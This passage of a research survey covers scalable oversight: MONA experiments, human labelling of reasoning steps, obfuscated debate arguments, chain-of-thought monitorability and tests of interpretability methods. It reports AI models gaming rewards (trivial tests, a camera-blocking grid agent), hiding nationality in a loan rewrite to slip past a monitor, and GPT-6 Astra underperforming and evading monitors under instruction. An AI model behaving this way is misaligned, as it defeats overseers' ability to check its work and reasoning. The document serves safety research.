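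Farquhar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that all had the same expected output, so they were trivial to pass. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on hidden, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training but wrote better programs. The set-up was somewhat artificial because, to leave room for improvement during training, the prompt told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution.

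In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the text. For a Welsh teacher, it described nearly equal income and expenses as "a very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English applicant, whom the data marked for rejection, it warned of very little disposable income. Models trained with MONA scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application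 didn't affect their decisions.

One run suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide its reasoning. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still used the hidden code. They think the model was reluctant to discuss nationality before training, and that this shaped what it learned.

The remaining environment was a small grid world in which an agent was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in, but an agent could score with both blocks by first using one to obstruct the camera. An agent trained to look only one step ahead pushed in a single block, while agents with longer horizons learned to obstruct the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game, expecting ordinary training to make bidders collude. The bidders tried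 collusion but did not settle on it, and the researchers left the game out of their main results.

### What MONA asks of the overseer

The overseer has to judge in advance whether a step is useful, though she doesn't have to detect reward hacking. In the safest version of approval, she judges whether the step would help her finish the task herself. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to judge how useful the step would be if the AI continued the task, since people can evaluate many plans they couldn't carry out. She could also consult experts or a prediction market, in which people bet on how well the step will turn out. But in the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden code, correctly predict a high score and bid up the approval without telling her why.

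Approval must not depend on what happens after the step. When the researchers tested this in the loan task by basing approval on a fixed copy of the decision-maker's response to the rewritten application, the model soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of the text, and reward hacking returned. *RLHS*, the study of customer ratings, found an advantage in judging advice with hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues regard the flattery it dealt with as a single-step problem, which they would address by other methods, using foresight to prevent longer schemes.

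This restriction can keep a system from learning good actions that its overseer would not see as good. In a 2016 game of Go, AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved it. Such a system could still surpass its overseer to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would expect to collect after the step, perfect training produces a policy that does at least as well as the expert.

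No one has yet tested how good a human overseer's foresight would be. In the experiments with Gemini, language models rated the steps. In the grid world, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted, then added random noise. The agent still performed well under considerable noise if they let it look further ahead, but a developer would have to choose how far without being able to see which agents were cheating. People's mistakes about the future are also unlikely to be random.

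MONA does not prevent a hack that fits within one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Each step must therefore be short enough that people can judge it and that it cannot cause unacceptable harm on its own. The model also still has an incentive to impress whoever approves the current step. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for systems of the time, whose hacks they expected developers to notice and correct.

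### Process rewards in 2025 and 2026

Much training of reasoning models now rewards final answers that a program can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as common in mathematics and coding. It notes that process rewards give more frequent feedback but are harder to collect, and easier to hack if poorly specified. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on outcomes only. The guide infers from OpenAI's publications that OpenAI also uses process reward models, but the company hasn't disclosed how it trained its reasoning models.

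Process reward models remain common in research, mostly as an addition to answer checking. In *PRIME* (2026), a model rewarded only for right answers averaged 37.1% on a set of reasoning tests. When the reward also required another language model to judge the reasoning consistent, the average rose to 41.7%. Step scores are riskier when used alone. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they can reward fluent solutions with wrong answers. The paper adjusts the scores of wrong solutions so that these solutions cannot gain from a general bias in the reward model. This adjustment also requires an answer key.

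Researchers have also found ways to produce step scores without human annotators, often from final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model only to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, and reports that the model gets better at judging individual steps as a result. It is often unclear whether an AI agent's action was correct, so developers estimate this from what eventually happened, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains. These methods save labour but give up much of the protection that Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted. If a deceptive step tends to produce a good result, a score derived from results will favour it, as happened when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on loan decisions.

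According to *PRO-Step* (2026), most of this research still concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step labels to biological protocols, the instructions for laboratory experiments, and cites similar work in medicine and other sciences. These protocols are closer to the tasks Ought had in mind, because nobody can confirm that a protocol works without carrying it out.

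## Evidence on whether people can judge individual reasoning steps

Suppose a judge is right about 98% of the steps she checks, and her mistakes are independent. Multiplying across the steps, as a process reward model does with its scores, gives her a 67% chance of checking a correct 20-step solution without a false alarm, so she rejects about a third of correct 20-step solutions. She accepts a 20-step solution with exactly one wrong step only about 1.4% of the time, because she has to miss that step (a 2% chance) and raise no false alarm on the other 19 (a 68% chance). At the same accuracy, she would accept fewer than 2% of correct 200-step proofs.

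More judges help a great deal if their mistakes are independent. If three such judges vote on each step, the majority is right 99.9% of the time, and about 98% of correct 20-step solutions are accepted. If the same steps mislead all three, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

### How often annotators agree

For PRM800K, OpenAI's set of 800,000 step labels, Lightman and colleagues screened annotators with 30 test questions on which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Annotators had to match those marks at least 75% of the time, but this entry requirement didn't measure the accuracy of the finished labels. The researchers also mixed 10 to 20 hidden test problems into each round of labelling and dropped annotators whose performance fell too far. Annotators saw no worked solutions, but they did see each problem's final answer, partly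 because it could help them notice their own misunderstandings. People labelling a problem nobody has solved wouldn't have that help.

Annotators had trouble agreeing even on grade-school arithmetic when they had a worked solution to refer to. Uesato and colleagues had more than one person label a fifth of their solutions. They then removed problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous and the work of annotators who often disagreed with the others, which together made up about 20% of their data.

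The most informative figures come from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step or found none. The experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam for the job. They were still slower and less accurate when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts judged each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, one at a time, until three gave the same verdict. The researchers discarded any solution on which no three experts agreed.

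| Problems | First three experts agreed: solutions with an error | First three experts agreed: solutions without one | Right answers with a wrong step behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The agreement figures exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded. With those included, the first three experts were unanimous on roughly 46% of solutions. If each expert independently had the same chance of reaching the right verdict, that chance would be about 77% per solution, or around 97% per step for solutions of seven or eight steps. This estimate is very rough because solutions differ in difficulty and experts can agree on a wrong verdict. Locating the first error is also harder than judging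 whether a solution contains one.

In fewer than 1% of cases, mostly olympiad problems, the experts agreed that every step was correct although the final answer didn't match the reference. Some of the references may have been wrong, but these cases are probably the closest the data comes to showing evaluator failure, and the researchers could spot them only because they had an answer key. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the discarded solutions may have been too hard for the annotators to judge, which means that the benchmark partly leaves out the problems on which human judgment fails.

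### Harder mathematics and other fields

Mathematicians can still label the steps of Olympiad proofs, but the work is slow. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to 80 recent problems from three leading models of the time and hired mathematicians to grade all 1,860 steps. The graders had the official solutions, and each grade went through three rounds of review. This took more than 500 hours, about two and a half per solution. The mathematician Terence Tao had said that "you can't hire enough humans" to grade such proofs for training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

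The graders also needed a convention for steps that follow from an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues counted these steps as wrong. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the first error, because a later step can be valid algebra applied to a wrong number. Two careful annotators could therefore label the same step differently even if both read it correctly.

There is less evidence from other fields. In software testing, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and changed 46 of them (10.2%). If each label independently had a 10.2% chance of being wrong, only about 12% of 20-step solutions would have every label right.

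*PRO-Step* concerns models that search for documents before answering a question. Human annotators agreed with 84% of the step labels from the language model QwQ-32B. A more capable model also audited the labels, and agreement was measured with *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The paper attributes the last figure to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds "new useful information". That figure is imprecise because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but process supervision was supposed to make these steps easy to judge.

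For laboratory protocols, *BioPRM* reports that two reviewers with biological expertise agreed without seeing the proposed labels. This is encouraging, but the researchers filtered out records with unresolved disagreements, and language models had produced many of the errors by altering sound protocols. Such planted errors may be easier to recognise than those a model makes when trying to get a protocol right.

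Annotators can also rely on AI help. The interface described in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows them a model's assessment of each proof and its guess at the first wrong step, with the instruction not to trust either by default. Wu's participants usually failed to notice that someone had swapped their choices, which gives some reason to doubt that an instruction is enough. Comparing annotators who see the model's verdict with annotators who don't would measure its effect.

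### Convincing steps in a wrong argument

All these studies assume that a wrong argument contains a step that a competent person would recognise as wrong. Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post *Debate update* describes a case where that assumption fails. In tests of debate with people as both the debaters and the judge, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these *obfuscated arguments* and had no fix for them.

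Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument of 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Each step then has a 99% chance of being true, so a judge who accepts any step that is at least 95% likely will accept all 100, even though the argument is certainly wrong. The opening calculation doesn't apply here because the doubts about the steps aren't independent, since they all concern the same error.

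The honest debater can point out that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a long argument that is correct, and the judge could not tell which complaint was valid. She could protect herself by rejecting every long argument whose steps are slightly uncertain, but she would lose most of what she wanted a more capable system for.

Splitting the steps into smaller ones doesn't necessarily help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI can become too long for even the AI to write out when it is broken into steps people can judge. Debate protocols can therefore explore only part of the breakdown, and natural designs run into obfuscated arguments again. Theorists have since proved that a modified protocol avoids the problem under certain assumptions, but whether real arguments satisfy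 them is still an open question.

Barnes and Christiano's evidence comes from people trying to win debates, so it doesn't show how often models produce obfuscated arguments by accident. The step-labelling benchmarks can't be used to estimate this either, because most of their solutions are short and their makers kept only those with a settled verdict.

One small test with AI judges suggests that closer checking can leave some valid proofs unverified. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 research-level proofs that experts had already assessed. A language model reading each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. A system that made the model justify each step and trace every outside result used in the proof caught all 10, but failed to verify 3 valid proofs. The opening arithmetic predicts this pattern for a strict judge of steps.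 However, the test covered only errors that someone had been able to find.

### Written steps and the reasoning behind them

Annotators grade a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, but this may not be how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. If it is unfaithful, process supervision trains the model's account of its reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

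The last column of the table above is weak evidence that this happens. More than half of the right answers to Omni-MATH problems came with a wrong step, and an answer that is right despite a mistake in its derivation may have come from somewhere else. But two mistakes can also cancel out, and ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error even if the claim is true.

Planting a hint in the question gives a more direct test. Researchers find cases where the hint changes a model's answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, an annotator could have approved every step without learning why the model chose its answer. Later models may do better or worse.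 A model can easily use a hint in a multiple-choice question without mentioning it, but its written reasoning should reveal more about a long calculation that it can't do without writing it down.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising a model for the bad intentions it wrote down could remove them from the text while the misbehaviour continued. The loan experiment with MONA had a similar outcome, although the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding there. This is a concern for process supervision, which also rewards or penalises the written steps.

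OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released on 3 September, reports that the model has lower *monitorability* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone reading the chain of thought can detect what a model is doing. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

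OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning and considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That comparison would be weaker if the flags depended on reading the chain of thought, since a less monitorable model would then receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. The overview doesn't explain the decline in monitorability, so it isn't evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused it. OpenAI concludes that auditing has to go beyond the chain of thought.

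### Step labels inferred from final answers

The best-known way to derive step labels from final answers is Math-Shepherd, a method that judges a step by where it leads. A language model completes the solution from that step $n$ times, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer $a^*$:

$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a^*)$$

If 6 of 8 completions end correctly, the step's score is 0.75. Developers can train on the score or turn it into a yes-or-no label. *SCAN* (2025) leniently labels a step correct if at least one completion succeeds, and notes that such labels really measure the completing model's chance of success.

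*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the errors that result. A wrong step can be labelled correct if the model fixes it later, and a correct step can be labelled wrong if the model makes a mistake afterwards. With eight completions and the lenient rule, which accepts a step if any completion succeeds, a wrong step from which the model recovers 20% of the time has an 83% chance of being labelled correct. On a problem so hard that only 5% of completions from a correct step succeed, that step has a 66% chance of being labelled wrong. The labels are therefore least reliable on hard problems, where people need the most help.

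Math-Shepherd labels steps without people and relies entirely on the answer key, so it can't label steps on a problem whose answer nobody knows. Even with a perfect key, it gives credit to flawed reasoning that reaches the correct answer. ProcessBench reports that such reasoning is common on olympiad problems.

Zheng and colleagues compared a Math-Shepherd reward model with one they trained on PRM800K's human labels. They also asked general language models to find the first error, and OpenAI's o1-mini did best among these. The scores below are the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero.

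| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd reward model | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Reward model trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| o1-mini, asked for the first error | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The two reward models started from different language models, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Other comparisons give similar results. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low scores on ProcessBench for a reward model trained on automatically generated labels in its own set-up, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors. But the choice of examples also matters. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025), a reward model trained on about 40,000 automatically labelled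 examples beat others trained on 200,000 to 500,000. The 40,000 were selected because the model was uncertain about them.

One option, based on the last row, is to use a capable model as the judge instead of people or answer keys. On the harder proofs in *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5, the best of 29 judges, scored 69.7 at finding the first error, on the same kind of scale, though it had written some of the solutions itself. Weaker judges called nearly every step correct. A reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Newer models presumably do better, but these benchmarks score every judge against human labels, so errors in the labels distort the scores, just as a flawed answer key distorts PGR.

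### Formal proof checkers

In mathematics, a computer can replace human judges of reasoning steps entirely. Mathematicians and models can write proofs in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a small program to check every inference. Fatigue and persuasive style don't affect the check. Obfuscated arguments fail too, because a proof with a false step won't pass. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses formal tools to produce step labels for training, partly because human annotators are expensive and rarely agree closely.

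People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, since those have no negatives. The checker can therefore accept a theorem that uses such a subtraction even though the theorem is false as its readers understand it. The checker also accepts theorems whose assumptions contradict each other, which are even easier to prove but apply to no real case.

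On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version. If each family has one main result, about 156 have formal versions, and people still have to check more than 200 by reading them.

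The remaining manuscripts needed that reading. OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalised results could contain problems, and the day after publication it withdrew three of these manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. It revised fourteen others, some to repair their proofs and some to clarify conditions. Lean would reject a formal proof invalidated by a sign error, but it can't catch a sign error in a manuscript that nobody has formalised, or in the translation from a manuscript to its formal statement.

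Checking a statement is far easier than checking its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counted twelve formal statements to read in an earlier OpenAI release, instead of 249 pages. Reading them still takes a specialist who knows the definitions and can tell whether an assumption is too strong. The release listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had done the reviewing so far. If agents also check whether the formal statements match the original mathematics, the one judgment that Lean leaves to people is made by the kind of system they were trying to verify.

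An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the October release did not endorse the proofs. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group maintains machine-made arguments still need human understanding and collective verification. Part of that work is judging whether a result is new or important, which no proof checker does.

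Few subjects outside mathematics have anything like Lean. Programmers can prove that a program meets a specification, but someone has to write the specification and judge whether it covers what users need. Nobody has a formal language for checking whether each step of a biological protocol or a forecast follows, so the labels still come from people, from models trained to agree with them, or from waiting to see what happens.

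## Tests of whether interpretations of a model's internals are correct

A model's answers and written reasoning can both mislead the person judging them. Its activations may be better evidence, because training for convincing outputs doesn't directly reward activations that people misread. Hubinger (2019) gives an early version of this argument in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He stresses that the post is his own interpretation of the views of Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time.

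On this view, developers would inspect what a model had learned before releasing it, and if they found something dangerous, they would discard the model and train another. They could test their tools with an *auditing game*, in which investigators look for a flaw that others have deliberately trained into a model. In Hubinger's example, one researcher alters an image classifier so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher must identify the change from the network's internals, without looking at any of its mistakes.

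Hubinger adds that such inspection helps only while the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Olah and his co-authors had also warned against careless use of interpretability in training, since a model rewarded for looking right in the researchers' interface may learn to fool the researchers. Olah was more optimistic than most of his colleagues in AI safety about how much people could understand, and thought they could translate a whole network into something like readable computer code, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. He expected models' concepts to become clearer as the models approached human ability, and more alien beyond that point.

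Christiano and colleagues ask how researchers would know that a translation of a model's activations into human concepts was correct. If one neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the vault, researchers could simply read that neuron, although it might instead track whether a person would think the diamond was there. The hard cases are those in which "the diamond is in the vault" corresponds to a complicated function of the model's activations. If that function is more complex than the model itself, the structure that researchers hope to find in the model can come from the function instead. Similarly, a codebreaker who chooses a key as long as the message can turn any string of letters into any text of that length, but the text then comes from the key.

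Researchers would have to choose between interpretations by checking whether interpretations of different parts of the model agree, and by judging which interpretation was less likely to rely on invented concepts. Christiano and colleagues point out that they had considered the same kinds of checks and penalties for training an honest reporter. If someone could fully define these checks and penalties, they might solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Without full definitions, researchers can't tell whether a collection of methods that works on today's models will work on more powerful ones.

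### From activations to a labelled feature

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, directions in the space of activations that each stand for one thing. A common tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items on a long list. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to language models. In a version that *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses on a model of brain recordings, the network computes

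$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $z$ lists how strongly each feature is present. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to make the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. If an activation has 1,000 numbers, $z$ might have 8,000 features, with perhaps 50 active at any one word.

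The features come without names. To label one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages where that feature is strongest. A person or another language model reads these passages and writes a label. If the passages are about forged paintings, false passports and counterfeit watches, the label might be "fakes". Researchers can then test this label by increasing the feature while the model answers an unrelated question and checking whether the model starts writing about fakes.

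Researchers make judgments at every stage of this process. They choose how many features to allow and how many can be active at once, and different settings might have produced separate features for art forgery and identity fraud. The training objective can't be used to decide which set of features is right, because it only measures how well the features rebuild the activations. The researchers also choose the text, the number of passages to read and how broad to make the label. The label "crime reporting" might fit the same passages and pass the same test, since strengthening a crime-reporting feature could well make the model write about forgery.

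The hardest judgment to notice is when to stop looking for explanations. An auditor who expects a harmless model may stop at the first harmless label that fits, while one who suspects deception may stop at the label "fakes". Neither has a rule for how many alternatives to try.

### Patterns that change with the text

Labeling a neuron by reading the text that activates it most can produce a convincing label that fails on other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the strongest examples described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they showed characters taking something out of a coat, a pocket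 or a briefcase.

To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the strongest examples for a neuron, others the strongest for a randomly chosen direction, and others random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, without knowing whether its sentences were strong examples or random ones.

| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
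|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators agreed on far fewer patterns in the random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining patterns. But a random direction appeared as meaningful as a neuron. The annotated neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the study's four collections of text.

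Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so that the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also covers only a narrow part of the language, so the extreme sentences differ from one collection to the next. The annotators contributed some error too, with one finding an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another finding 1.6.

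Some directions in BERT have a more stable meaning. The researchers sorted the sentences by how strongly they activated each neuron, divided them into fifths, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce. A researcher with only one collection couldn't have told which patterns would also appear in the others.

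### Scoring written explanations

A neuron's label should be right about the texts that don't activate the neuron as well as those that do. Suppose 200 passages in a collection mention Canada, and a neuron activates on 60 of them and on 40 other passages. The label "Canada" fits 60% of the passages that activate the neuron, but the neuron doesn't activate on 70% of the passages that mention Canada. Someone who reads only the ten passages with the strongest activations might find Canada in all of them and miss both problems.

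In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron activated on all texts that referred to the stated concept and no others. They also intervened on the neurons to see whether each influenced how the model used the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal influence of the kind described. They question whether ordinary language is a good medium for such explanations and whether single neurons are the right thing to explain.

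Sparse autoencoders were meant to provide better units of analysis than neurons, but high scores for their feature labels can also mislead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) state their main finding in their title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A random transformer is an untrained language model, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so a feature may reliably respond to a particular word and earn an accurate label. A label can therefore correctly describe when a feature activates without revealing anything the model learned in training.

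The paper's earlier title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the new one emphasizes the scores. Computer vision had a similar problem. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), researchers had shown by 2018 that some popular methods for highlighting the important pixels in a picture gave much the same results whether or not the model had been trained.

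### Interventions that work by another route

Changing a model's activations and observing the effect should show what the model uses. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. She then inserts that activation into the same component while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component seems to help it recall where landmarks are.

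Patching a single direction should locate the information more precisely. If $a$ and $b$ are the component's activations on the two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$b_{\text{patched}} = b + (v \cdot a - v \cdot b)\,v$$

Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a direction $v$ can produce the expected answer even if the model never uses $v$ to carry the information. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 4 for the Eiffel Tower and −4 for the Colosseum, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second could change the answer to "Paris", but it is 0 for both prompts. If a researcher replaces the Colosseum activation's component along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ with the Eiffel Tower's, the activation changes from (−4, 0) to (0, 4). The model then says "Paris" because the second number is 4, a value that neither prompt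 normally produces.

They found the same thing in a real language model, using sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which should end with "Anna". They searched automatically for a direction whose replacement changed the model's answer in the intended way. The search found one that appeared to encode the position of the names, in a layer that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing to the task. Such a search selects for any direction that has the right effect, so it can find illusory ones as well as real ones.

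Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in most layers of this type that lie between two components passing information to each other. They accept that some might be real signals that normally cancel out, but find it implausible that all of them are. The same mechanism could explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact in the model's output even when the fact doesn't seem to be stored in that layer. Interventions can also miss real causes, because when a researcher disables a component, others may take over its function.

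### Replacing some judgment with measurement

These failures are also evidence that interpretations can be tested. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) notes that researchers evaluate some methods by users' subjective ratings and others by measuring properties of the explanations. Researchers found many of the failures above only when they added such a measurement or a comparison with random directions or untrained models.

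Makelov and colleagues also describe a successful case on the sentences about names. They found a direction in the *residual stream*, the running set of activations that every layer reads and adds to. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which components handled the position of the names, which gave independent evidence of where to look. Further experiments confirmed how those components used the direction. This is much stronger evidence than a changed answer alone, but it requires detailed knowledge of the task, which is rarely available.

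*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to the BERT result by studying neurons that predict one particular next word, using examples from at least two kinds of text for each. The researchers also disabled the attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) associated with these neurons. The probability of the predicted word fell more on prompts where the head had been active, as their explanation implied. They concede that they could still misinterpret a neuron if the examples that activate it most strongly all came from one kind of text, and they didn't study weaker activations.

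Scoring labels on unseen text removes more of the original researcher's influence. Someone who hasn't seen the examples receives only the label and predicts which new passages will activate the feature. Researchers can mix in labels for random directions and untrained models, so that the scorer doesn't know which labels are being tested. A label that was persuasive only because of a few selected passages should get a low score. People still choose the passages, the passing score and the comparisons.

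Even a perfect score may not show whether the right label is "the diamond is present" or "an observer would think the diamond is present". Like the direct translator and the human simulator, the two labels differ only on passages that fool the observer, and someone has to recognise those passages to include them in the test. If nobody understands the tampering, the test faces the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

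### Reading activations as words

Some newer work tries to turn activations directly into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the *Jacobian lens*, which links each activation to the words it makes a model more likely to say. The researchers, at Anthropic, measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same word and all later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

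$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one prompt and leave the model's general tendency to mention something. The highest-scoring words serve as the description, so nobody has to write a label.

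When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with only the count. The lens produced words such as "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". The first two could simply reflect the request to introspect, but "halfway" and "done" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. A person still has to decide that "halfway" refers to progress in counting. Predicting when the word should appear across many prompts would test that reading.

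The researchers tested the lens mainly by intervention, such as swapping the amounts of two words' directions in an activation while leaving everything else unchanged. According to Anthropic, a representation of "France" can help the model recall the country's capital, currency or continent, which suggests that its meaning isn't tied to one task. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the representations that the lens identifies, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost more complex reasoning. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described depends partly on a direction that never affects the output. The lens should exclude such directions because it derives its own from measured effects on the output.

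Gurnee and colleagues predicted that if a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should change its behaviour when nobody interrupts. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the original, uninterrupted situations, although they hadn't trained it on that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens in those situations, and removing the corresponding representations largely reversed the improvement. This is better evidence than a plausible list of words, because the prediction could have failed. It is stronger evidence that those representations affect behaviour than it is for any particular interpretation of a single word.

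Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the work. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), grew out of several rounds of discussion with one of Anthropic's researchers, while Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. They could therefore influence the experiments, but their commentary isn't an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* comes closer to one by reproducing a small example on an open model.

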